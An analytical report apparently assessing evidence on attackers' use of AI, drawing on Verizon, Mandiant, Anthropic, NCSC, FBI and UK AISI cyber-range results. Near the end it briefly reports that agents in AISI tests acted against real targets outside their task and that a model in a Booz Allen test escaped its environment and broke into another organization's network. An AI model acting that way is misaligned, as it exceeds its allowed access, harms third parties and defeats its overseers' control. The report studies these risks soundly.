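The broadest record is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, pools anonymized cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurance brokers. This edition includes more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches, meaning confirmed disclosures of data to an unauthorized party.

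Insurers can give Verizon cases that CrowdStrike's sensors did not record. But Verizon can only count what its contributors wrote down, and it says it often lacks the specific details of an incident. For example, an insurer settling a ransomware claim has little reason to ask whether the attackers used AI.

Verizon reports that the median threat actor researched or used AI help with 15 documented hacking techniques, and that some did so with 40 or 50. Most of the AI-assisted malware work repeated what existing malware did, with a median of 55 known examples for the same function. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Verizon's key findings don't include the share of breaches in which attackers used AI.

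Verizon produced its AI analysis with Anthropic, according to TechTarget, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) confirms that some of the results come from its study of banned Claude accounts. The finding therefore describes people who misused Claude rather than the 22,000 breaches, and many of these "actors" may never have breached anything. Verizon and Anthropic are not independent sources on this point, because they largely draw on the same accounts.

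In Verizon's breach data, exploiting a software flaw was the first step in 31% of breaches, more than any other method, while the abuse of stolen credentials fell to 13%. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), described this as happening "in an AI world". Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) called the flaws "AI-detected vulnerabilities". However, Verizon's 31% covers all exploited flaws, regardless of who found them or what tool they used.

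Unfixed security flaws could also explain the rise. The median organization had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before. Organizations fully fixed 26% of such flaws, down from 38%, and the median time to finish rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers would have had more ways in even without AI, although AI may have helped some of them break in faster.

Verizon's press release changed a second AI figure. It says that employees' use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%, but in the report, 45% is the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". CrowdStrike's press office had treated the 89% figure in much the same way three months earlier.

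CrowdStrike classed 82% of its detections as malware-free, yet Verizon found ransomware, which is malware, in 48% of breaches. Both figures can be right, because a breach is an attack that succeeded, while a detection may involve an intruder who was stopped before installing anything. CrowdStrike's 2020 definition of "malware-free" would also include some ransomware attacks.

Mandiant investigates break-ins, so it knows more about each case than an insurer does. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, though that figure doesn't show how many cases Mandiant investigated. It judged that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI, but gave no percentage.

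The word "direct" is important in that verdict, because Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) confirms in the same sentence that attackers were abusing AI inside networks they had broken into. Suppose the intruder at the furniture importer has a chatbot write the script he uses to search for passwords. He got in because the bookkeeper believed a phone call, so Mandiant would presumably attribute the breach to human failure. CrowdStrike could label his gang AI-enabled and count every attack the gang made that year. The two companies would publish conclusions that sound opposite, even though they agreed on every fact of the case.

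Google's separate threat intelligence team, which tracks hackers' misuse of AI, found that they rely on it especially in the early phases of an attack. Mandiant's summary of that work lists lures closely tailored to the victim, malware that queries a language model while it runs, and "distillation attacks", which aim to copy the workings of a company's own model. LAMEHUG is an example of the second. The list supports CrowdStrike's claim that such uses exist, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

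### What attackers asked Claude to do

Unlike an incident responder, an AI company can read what attackers asked for, but it usually can't see what happened to their victims.

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations across 482 techniques.

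Most of the 832 accounts used Claude for preparation. 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code so that security software would miss them. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after gaining access. Lateral movement made up 0.7% of all observations.

That bears on CrowdStrike's breakout time, which ends when an attacker moves laterally. If the accounts were typical of criminals in 2025, AI was seldom involved in that move, and it is hard to see how it could account for much of the fall to 29 minutes. A script for extracting passwords could still speed up a breakout without counting as lateral movement, so this evidence doesn't refute the press release's claim that AI sped attackers up, but it is better than the evidence the release gives for it.

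The accounts may not be typical, though. Anthropic selected them because it had enough detail to map their techniques, and it gives no total for all the accounts it banned. If Anthropic bans an account while its owner is still writing malware, the owner can't go on to use it for lateral movement, so early-stage uses will look more dominant than they would without the bans. People who run DeepSeek on their own servers don't appear in the data.

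Anthropic scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score is the sum of ratings for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the harm that did or could follow. Because Anthropic adds these instead of multiplying them, someone who builds working malware can score well above zero even if there is no known victim.

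Guru and colleagues give a sensible defense of this choice. They want to find dangerous users early, and a multiplied score would ignore anyone who hadn't hurt somebody yet. But this choice means the jump from 33% to 56% doesn't show that attacks succeeded more often, and the researchers say better detection may explain part of the jump. They also see a real shift towards work inside networks, with searches for accounts up 8.9% and help with phishing down 8.6%. These changes are modest compared with the jump in the risk score, and the researchers describe the ranking of the most common techniques as fairly stable.

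The finding that attackers mostly used familiar techniques also needs care, because breaking an attack into known techniques can miss a new way of combining them. Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 observations into the catalogue, but it has no entry for an agent that chains the stages of an attack together by itself. The Chinese campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques, no more than several accounts that were rated low risk, yet it received the maximum score of 100.

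Anthropic found that 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, its programming agent. This doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's February judgement that attackers had "evidently not" adopted AI agents at scale, because the two concern different uses of agents. A criminal who has Claude Code write and debug a password stealer is using an agent, but he isn't letting it carry out the intrusion. Little of the use in Anthropic's data was for work in live networks, which fits CrowdStrike's judgement quite well.

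### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

None of these organizations published the share of real attacks that involved AI. Another source did, but its method was flawed.

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, released a working paper called *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, based on some 2,800 incidents. For each incident, the researchers looked at which group was responsible and whether that group used AI.

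The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others criticized the paper that autumn. Beaumont mainly complained that, without evidence, it described nearly every major ransomware gang as using AI. MIT took the paper down and posted a notice that it was being revised in light of recent reviews.

If the labels lacked evidence, the total was unreliable. Even with perfect labels, the method would have counted attacks by gangs that had ever used AI, rather than attacks in which AI was used. The difference can be large because a few gangs carry out most ransomware attacks. Suppose ten gangs carry out 80 of every 100 attacks, each has used a chatbot exactly once, to tidy up a ransom note, and no other attackers have used AI. Counting by gang gives an AI share of 80%, when the true share is at most 10%.

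CrowdStrike's 89% figure has the second problem, because it counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not each attack used it. It doesn't obviously have the first, because CrowdStrike describes particular evidence for several of its groups. CrowdStrike also reports only a growth rate and doesn't claim that most attacks used AI. But readers who see the figure described as a rise in "AI-enabled attacks" will assume that every attack counted used AI, the same confusion that is built into the MIT paper's method.

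### The change in autumn 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

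On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Officials pointed to the hundreds of flaws that large companies were now fixing in a single update. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts still had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

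Three weeks later, the NCSC's tone had changed. Three of its staff wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published on 24 November, that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors were reporting attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses originally built for authorized security testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the consequences ranged from outages to compromised systems.

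It seems odd that attacks had been rising since September if experts saw no increase at the start of November. The statements may cover different things, since AI-assisted attacks can rise while total exploitation stays flat if existing attackers swap their old tools for new ones. There may also have been a delay, because victims take time to notice and report an intrusion, and an agency may only recognize a September increase in November. The annual review that Horne was launching must also have been written some time before the launch. I think delay is more likely, because the NCSC's statement describes attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent, which should have added to the total.

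The NCSC didn't publish a count, so its "marked rise" could be from two cases to twelve or from 200 to 1,200. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency did name the tools it meant: Artex (which was getting the most attention), Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The NCSC's claim is more specific than CrowdStrike's "AI-enabled" label because it concerns attacks in which somebody ran an agent, not groups that once used a chatbot.

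Investigators also have a better chance of recognizing these attacks than they had with AI-written emails. An agent that probes everything a company has on the internet in quick succession is noisy, and the NCSC considers the frameworks easy to detect for now. Investigators sometimes also learn what the attacker told the agent. Johnson quotes Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, on an attack against a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert commands into a database query. CrowdStrike evidently knew what the instructions contained, since Loui could describe how rudimentary they were.

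Japan supplied the only official figure of the season. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to 52.

The Japanese figure counts breaches whether or not anyone used AI, so it doesn't depend on labelling attacks as AI-enabled, but it can't show what caused the rise. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. One break-in at a company that runs systems for hundreds of clients could also produce hundreds of reports, and 16 days is a short time. Even so, an eightfold jump is far larger than anything in CrowdStrike's annual figures, and it came as the NCSC and CrowdStrike both saw agents spreading.

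The FBI issued its broadest warning on 5 December, saying that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. The notice uses "super intelligence" for AI, as an executive order requires. The FBI didn't name the agencies attacked or the groups responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA was no more precise earlier that week, when it said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

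The FBI's earlier alert, on 13 November, said Artex had been used maliciously since at least August. This doesn't conflict with the date in the December notice, which covers agent frameworks in general and a particular set of campaigns. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Faisal's *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (2026) describes the attacks in a subheading as running "Without a Human in the Loop", but the FBI's phrase is "largely automated".

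ThreatRoundup also gives a count that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about who used AI. Internet scans between 1 June and 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control consoles, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the tool disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. The tool therefore spread very quickly in the same weeks as the official warnings. The count doesn't measure the number of attackers, because some consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and one attacker may run several.

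Future counts may rise partly because of the warnings. The December notice lists 102 internet addresses and the traces Artex leaves, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Companies will now search their records for those traces, and some will find attacks from September or October they had missed.

### Comparing the records

| Source | Unit counted | Vantage point | Finding on AI |
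|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | Cases from almost 100 contributors | No share of breaches among its key findings; AI figures come from Anthropic's accounts |
| Mandiant | Investigations totalling over 500,000 hours, 2025 | Inside victims' networks | Attackers used AI, but it was not the direct cause of breaches |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | Attackers' requests to Claude | Mostly preparation; 6.5% used it for lateral movement |
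| MIT Sloan and Safe Security | About 2,800 ransomware incidents | Incidents sorted by gang | About 80% attributed to AI; withdrawn |
| NCSC | Incidents, number unpublished, since September 2026 | Reports from British organizations | "Marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks |
| Japan's privacy regulator | 830 breach reports, 1–16 October 2026 | Reports from organizations that suffered breaches | Sharp rise; AI's share unknown |
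| FBI | Campaigns, number unpublished, since at least October 2026 | Investigations and technical traces | "Largely automated" attacks |

The sources agree most clearly that AI has brought few new techniques. Verizon found little AI-assisted malware work without a precedent, the NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and CrowdStrike had judged in February that AI mainly improved existing methods. Verizon's finding rests on a catalogue that can't capture a new kind of automation, but the NCSC looked at actual incidents and reached the same view.

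Much of the apparent disagreement comes from dates. Mandiant's verdict and Verizon's data cover periods ending no later than the end of 2025, before Artex existed. Verizon acknowledges in its press release that its data predate the latest AI models. Because the periods differ, Mandiant's verdict doesn't show that AI plays a minor part in breaches in December 2026, nor do the warnings from autumn 2026 confirm the 89% rise in 2025.

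The current share of attacks that involve AI is still disputed. George Kurtz put it at almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike tracked in a month, but none of these records gives a comparable figure. The British statement and the Japanese numbers are consistent with a share of that size, but also with 10%. Neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published the two counts needed to check his figure: the incidents in which investigators found an AI agent at work, and all the incidents they examined over the same period.

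## Whether AI makes attackers faster or more capable

Verizon, Britain's NCSC and CrowdStrike all found few new hacking techniques in attacks that used AI. But AI might still let criminals use old techniques to succeed at attacks they couldn't have carried out before. It might also help them carry out their usual attacks faster or more often, which is what the evidence for 2025 mostly supports. The evidence that AI makes attackers more capable has become much better since, though most of it comes from tests, not real attacks.

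### How more attacks can look like better attackers

Suppose a gang emails 100 companies a year and gets into five of them. If a chatbot then writes the emails, the gang might email 300 companies and get into 15. Its members would be no more skilled, and their success rate would still be 5%. If AI had instead made each email three times as effective, the gang would have got into 15 of the original 100. A security company that counts intrusions would see 15 in both cases. To tell them apart, it would also need to count failed attempts, and hardly anyone reports a phishing email that the recipient deleted.

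More attempts can even get a gang into a company that used to be too hard for it to breach. If each attempt on a bank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a gang that tries ten times a year has about a 1% chance of getting in. If it tries 1,000 times a year, the chance is about 63%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is roughly true when the gang phishes different employees. If the gang's tools only try known flaws and the bank has fixed them all, more attempts don't help.

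Working faster can also make attackers more capable when they face a deadline. If a company fixes a flaw within 30 days, a criminal who needs 60 days to write an attack for it will be too late, but could attack the company in time if AI cut that work to two days.

"More capable" can mean able to do something new to the attacker or something no attacker has done before. A beginner who uses a chatbot to pull passwords out of a backup server has gained a capability, although professionals have done this for years. Verizon found that AI-assisted malware work mostly repeated what existing malware did, which is good evidence that AI wasn't inventing much but hardly any evidence of what beginners could do.

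### What the February report claims about skill

In the foreword to the February report, George Kurtz writes that AI "elevated less sophisticated threat actors and amplified the most advanced ones". The chapter on AI makes more cautious claims about both groups and says that a third group gained the most.

According to the chapter, AI mainly improved established techniques in 2025 and did not create new ways to attack. Attackers typically needed technical skill to use it successfully, including the expertise to spot errors in its output. CrowdStrike accepts that unskilled attackers used AI to do things they didn't understand well enough to do alone, but says they often made operational errors because they couldn't recognize its mistakes. It thinks moderately resourced groups "highly likely benefit the most," but the foreword doesn't mention them.

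The foreword is right that AI helped some beginners, but it leaves out how often the help went wrong. Its claim about the most advanced groups has less support. The chapter details only one case of an advanced group using AI, FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG malware, which CrowdStrike says did not materially change what the group could do.

CrowdStrike's example of a moderately resourced group is PUNK SPIDER. Six pages later, the ransomware chapter lists the same gang among the "sophisticated" ones and gives VICE SPIDER as an example of a moderately skilled one. The two descriptions are compatible, since a gang can be skilled but short of staff. Still, CrowdStrike's example of who gains most from AI is a gang that was already good at breaking in. The report gives no measurements to support its ranking of who gains most from AI.

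Mid-level hackers could plausibly gain the most from AI. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps and fails if any of them fails. Without AI, a beginner completes each step 5% of the time, a mid-level hacker 50% and an expert 95%. Then suppose an AI model writes a script for each step, and the script works 60% of the time. When it fails, the beginner repairs it 10% of the time, the mid-level hacker 70% and the expert 95%.

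| Attacker | Completes the intrusion without AI | With AI that is right 60% of the time | With AI that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Almost never | 11% | 79% |
| Mid-level | 3% | 53% | 93% |
| Expert | 77% | 90% | 99% |

With the weaker AI, the mid-level hacker gains 50 percentage points, while the beginner gains only 11 and the expert 13. The beginner gains little because errors pile up over five steps and he can't fix them. When the AI makes few errors, he has little to fix and succeeds about four times in five. The numbers are invented, but they show how CrowdStrike could have been right both in February, when it said mid-level groups gained most, and in October, when it warned about low-skilled hackers, if the models improved in between.

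### CrowdStrike's changing account of beginners

CrowdStrike had made a stronger claim about lower-skilled attackers before the February report. In a post on its 2025 *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that these attackers were using AI to automate tasks that once took advanced expertise, such as writing scripts and developing malware. It gave FunkLocker and SparkCat as examples of malware built with generative AI.

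FunkLocker is a good example of AI making attackers more capable, since its makers seem to have been inexperienced. SparkCat is not a good example, because the February report presents it as malware that uses AI, not as malware that AI helped create. CrowdStrike seems to have quietly dropped its earlier claim that AI helped create SparkCat.

The claim that AI makes attackers more capable, and not just faster, had reappeared by August 2026. Cyber Daily, an Australian news site, reported CrowdStrike's view that AI was making attacks easier for less-skilled attackers and letting hackers work faster and "at higher relative skill levels". The examples from state-sponsored groups included reverse shells, which are programs that connect from a victim's machine back to the attacker and wait for commands. These had professional comments in the code and reconnected automatically if disconnected. Criminals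 used scripts and password collectors that an AI model had probably written.

A competent programmer can write a reverse shell that reconnects, and free hacking tools have included them for years, so the AI probably saved a state group a few hours of work. For a criminal who can't program, the same file could preserve access to a network that they would otherwise lose. CrowdStrike can't tell which of these happened from the code alone. It would have to know what the attacker could do beforehand, which it sometimes does for groups it has tracked for years but rarely for new ones.

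In October, Geller reported a warning that low-skilled hackers were likely to become a lot more dangerous over the following 12 months. Unlike the February forecasts, this one has an end date, October 2027, but it includes no way to measure the danger. Part of the evidence was that two groups with simple harnesses had still broken into numerous organizations. This doesn't quite show what unskilled people can do, because a skilled hacker may choose a simple harness when it is good enough. The attack on the Argentine healthcare organization is more relevant, because anyone could have written the attacker's instruction.

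According to Thoelcke, Kurtz said in December that the current threat landscape was the worst of his career. His decades in security give his view some weight, but it is an overall impression that doesn't separate faster attackers from more capable ones.

### How journalists and other experts responded

Journalists who covered the February report mostly accepted its warning. Palmer wrote that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled, but also reported CrowdStrike's point that attackers used AI to optimize existing methods. He quoted Adam Meyers as saying of AI-assisted malware, "we expect to see more of this".

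Ken Underhill went further in an April article for eSecurity Planet about the CrowdStrike report, writing that generative AI was "lowering the barrier to entry for sophisticated attacks" because attackers used it to write more convincing phishing emails and streamline their work. Those advantages are real, but they only weakly support his claim, since a better email can get a beginner onto one laptop but a sophisticated attack depends on what the beginner can do from there.

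In August, the French article *CrowdStrike alerte sur des cyberattaques plus furtives, accélérées par l'IA*, in Le Monde Informatique, still described the 89% as a rise in attacks involving AI. It adds that hackers can now analyse published flaws faster and generate sample attack code, then cites CrowdStrike's figure for exploitation within 48 hours. But that figure covers only flaws with published sample attack code, which the attackers could have copied, so it is evidence of speed but doesn't show that AI gave anyone the ability to write an attack.

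Mandiant and Sophos expressed doubts, though both were writing about their own cases and not responding to CrowdStrike. Mandiant's reason was that most successful intrusions still resulted from basic human and systemic failures.

The disagreement is partly about what attackers lacked. If a phone call is enough to get in, writing code isn't what holds criminals back, and AI that writes code won't change much. SCATTERED SPIDER's three-hour intrusion in mid-2025 supports both sides. The group called the victim's help desk to get a password reset, which took no programming. Later it took the virtual disk of the server that held the company's accounts, attached it to another virtual machine with no security software, and copied the password database. Few beginners would know how to do that, but it is the sort of thing a chatbot can explain. CrowdStrike doesn't mention AI in its account, and the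 group evidently knew the method already.

### What an experiment would have to compare

Data from real intrusions can't show whether AI makes attackers faster or more capable, because nobody knows how the same attacker would have done without it. An experiment can, if it gives similar people the same practice network, lets only half of them use AI, and records both who succeeds and how long they take.

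Suppose 10 of 50 beginners without AI get into the network, taking two hours on average, while 30 of 50 with AI get in, taking three hours on average. AI has tripled the number who succeed, but the average time is longer because many of the additional 20 were slow at a task on the edge of their ability. Comparing only the average times would wrongly suggest that AI made the beginners less effective.

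CrowdStrike's breakout time has the same weakness. If 100 breakouts average 29 minutes, adding 20 two-hour breakouts by beginners who would have failed without AI raises the average to about 44 minutes. Breakout time could therefore have risen in 2025 if AI had mainly created new attackers. It fell, which fits better with existing criminals getting quicker, whether or not AI was the cause.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run a different kind of experiment, in which a model carries out the whole attack alone. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the institute's latest test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. This limitation matters less for beginners, because if a model can carry out an attack from a one-line goal, so can a beginner who is able to start the model. For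 experts, the test shows how much work they could hand over, but not how much better they and the model would perform together.

### AISI's tests up to spring 2026

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared models on self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application. AISI rated each task by how long it takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

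For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. If an intrusion consisted of ten such tasks and the model couldn't retry any of them, it would complete all ten about 11% of the time. The token limit makes models look weaker than they are, but the result fits CrowdStrike's view that AI users in 2025 typically needed the skill to catch its errors.

The pace then picked up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, or increasing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Results from METR, a nonprofit that runs similar tests on software engineering, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Two models that AISI tested after February, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either of AISI's trends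 predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so the test was too easy to measure its full ability.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

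A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. But the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on the ranges and found that they would probably do even better with more. Buying more tokens takes no knowledge of hacking, so a beginner with money can make up for some of the skill he lacks.

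These two networks had no defences, and the model started with access to them. A model that can take over such a network can do a lot of damage to a small company that has neglected its security, but the result is only weak evidence that it could take over a bank's network.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range it built with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's NCSC helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that nobody deliberately planted a way in.

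The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive research. Corporate staff, management and researchers have separate account systems. Its protections include automated security software, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. Its goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research system's built-in administrator account.

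AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in the headline must refer to an especially quick run, since the median is about three times as long. The 12 successes are unlikely to be luck, because a model that solved the test 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

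This result is mainly about capability. Fifteen hours isn't fast, and a skilled team might well beat it, but the older model couldn't do the task at all, and the newer ones did it given only the goal. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges.

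The models also devised new techniques, which CrowdStrike did not see attackers' AI do in 2025. Meyers has said that agents still haven't found new kinds of vulnerability in real attacks. These observations can both be true, because many attackers use cheaper models, and original research is unnecessary when the victim hasn't installed last year's updates.

### What the tests leave out

AISI turned off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary OpenAI customer shouldn't get the same results. But criminals can avoid safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, these were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking. AISI later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If an open model catches up with GPT-6.2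 Astra in six months, then by about June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy, which is within the 12 months of CrowdStrike's October warning.

The network also had no person or AI responding to signs of an attack, only security software that worked automatically. The longer an attack takes, the more chances defenders have to notice it. Suppose they have a 10% chance of noticing the agent in any given hour. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 15.4 hours, would finish unnoticed about 20% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, at 42.6 hours, about 1% of the time. Both models succeed every time when nobody is watching, but the faster one would be far more capable against active defenders.

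Several other conditions made the test easier than AISI intended or than a real network would be. A mistake in the router's settings let the model appear to be inside the network and reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines. AISI left off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

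But a real company can also be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees, so nobody there could hand over a laptop to a caller from "the IT desk", as the furniture importer's bookkeeper did. It also had no forgotten old servers or cloud accounts, which most organizations have and many attackers target. AISI says a human guide, a larger budget or better software around the model could also improve the agents' results. It is unclear whether the test was harder or easier overall than attacking a typical company, though the agents would surely do worse against one with round-the-clock monitoring.

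Tests have also become less like real attacks in one respect. AISI used to give agents internet access because attackers have it, but in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of them around the end of September with live monitoring and tighter limits on access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

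Accidents like this are some of the evidence that agents can act outside a simulation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes another, from July, in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's working network. The American defence contractor also reports that in its own tests, a leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself, from scanning the target to controlling it. Booz Allen uses this to argue that the United States should speed up work on AI for both attack and defence, work in which it has a financial interest. Its other main point is that a model's danger depends heavily on the harness and tools that come with it, so testing the model alone can understate the risk. The spread of Artex supports this point, which doesn't depend on Booz Allen's motives.

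### Beginners, mid-level gangs and state groups

In 2025, AI gave some beginners new abilities. FunkSec's members released working ransomware, and some of North Korea's remote workers held programming jobs without being able to program. But the results were often poor. For example, FunkSec's victims could decrypt their files with a free tool. Beginners also had no reliable way to find out what was wrong with their work.

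By late 2026, beginners could download a harness, such as Artex, that ran most of an intrusion for them. This very probably makes them more capable, at least against organizations that haven't fixed known flaws. However, the named users of Artex so far are mostly Chinese state groups, so we can learn little from the published cases about how well beginners use it. A beginner with access to GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards could presumably attack much harder targets, but few beginners have that access.

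AI mostly made mid-level criminals faster in 2025. They already knew how to break in, and AI wrote scripts they could have written or found themselves, given time. When they faced unfamiliar software, though, a chatbot may have got them past an obstacle that would have stopped them. In late 2026 they can also attack many companies at once. The NCSC describes the new attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but doesn't claim they are cleverer. How much a ransomware gang gains from this depends on its other bottlenecks, since somebody still has to negotiate with the victims.

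State groups gained the least ability from AI in 2025 because they were already the most capable. AI saved the operators a lot of manual work in the campaign that Anthropic exposed, but LAMEHUG didn't save much. In 2026 the gain has been in scale, as with VAPOR PANDA's list of more than 200 targets. AI could make even experts more capable if a model can devise new techniques against a hardened network for $168. No public case yet shows a state group using a technique that its AI invented, but a group that had one would try hard to keep it secret.

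## The case for defending with AI

If AI lets attackers attempt more intrusions and finish them sooner, defenders can respond faster or make intrusions harder. CrowdStrike's February report recommends both, but its foreword is about responding faster, which the company's own AI agents are meant to help with.

### CrowdStrike's argument

George Kurtz's foreword and the report's introduction make an argument with four steps, and the evidence gets thinner as it goes on.

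| Step | What the report offers in support |
|---|---|
| Attackers move within minutes | Measured breakout times, with an average of 29 minutes in 2025 |
| People alone can't examine alerts that fast | The sentence "Human-only analysis struggles to keep pace", with no figure |
| Defenders therefore need AI agents that investigate and respond | A recommendation, with no comparison of teams that use agents and teams that don't |
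| The agents need a single platform that joins data from many systems | Cases of attackers moving between systems, with no comparison of one supplier and several |

CrowdStrike's executives have since taken the first step of the argument further than the data support. *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026) quotes an analyst's summary of Kurtz's keynote at the company's September conference: "It's just runtime. There is no breakout time." The analyst had first listed times falling from two minutes to about 30 seconds, which resemble the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded each year rather than its much longer averages.

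The second step is plausible, though mainly because of staffing. CrowdStrike estimates that an analyst needs five minutes to triage an alert, or decide whether it is real and how urgent it is. That is well within 29 minutes if the analyst starts immediately, but if five other alerts come first, the analyst finishes after 30 minutes. A company with one analyst working 40 hours a week also has nobody watching for the other 128. It could hire more people or pay an outside team, but skilled responders seem to be scarce. Thoelcke reports that, according to Kurtz, companies without a retainer (an advance contract for help after a breach) now have to wait in line.

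CHATTY SPIDER's attack on the law firm is a partial counterexample, because CrowdStrike's human threat hunters spotted it before the theft was complete. They may have had AI help, since the report says AI agents now support threat hunting.

The third step doesn't follow for the fastest attacks. CrowdStrike's newest agents are supposed to cut investigations from hours to minutes, which is still too slow for a 27-second breakout. Only a defence already in place, such as a login check that rejects the attacker, can stop an attack that fast. Agents are most useful against attacks that take longer than the agent's investigation but less time than a person would need to get to the alert. The average breakout time of 29 minutes suggests there are many of these.

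There are good reasons for the fourth step, joining data. At the furniture importer, the laptop's records show a remote-support session, the file server's show an administrator logging in, and the storage service's show an upload. Each event is fairly ordinary by itself. But a company can see them together without buying everything from one supplier. The report's recommendation is only to "consolidate telemetry", and CrowdStrike's software accepts data from competitors. Kurtz goes further, writing that stopping breaches "requires a single platform".

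### How Charlotte AI handles one alert

Charlotte AI is CrowdStrike's collection of AI agents for security teams. Suppose the importer uses it. The bookkeeper gives the intruder control of her laptop at 10:00, and at 10:15 he lists every account in the firm.

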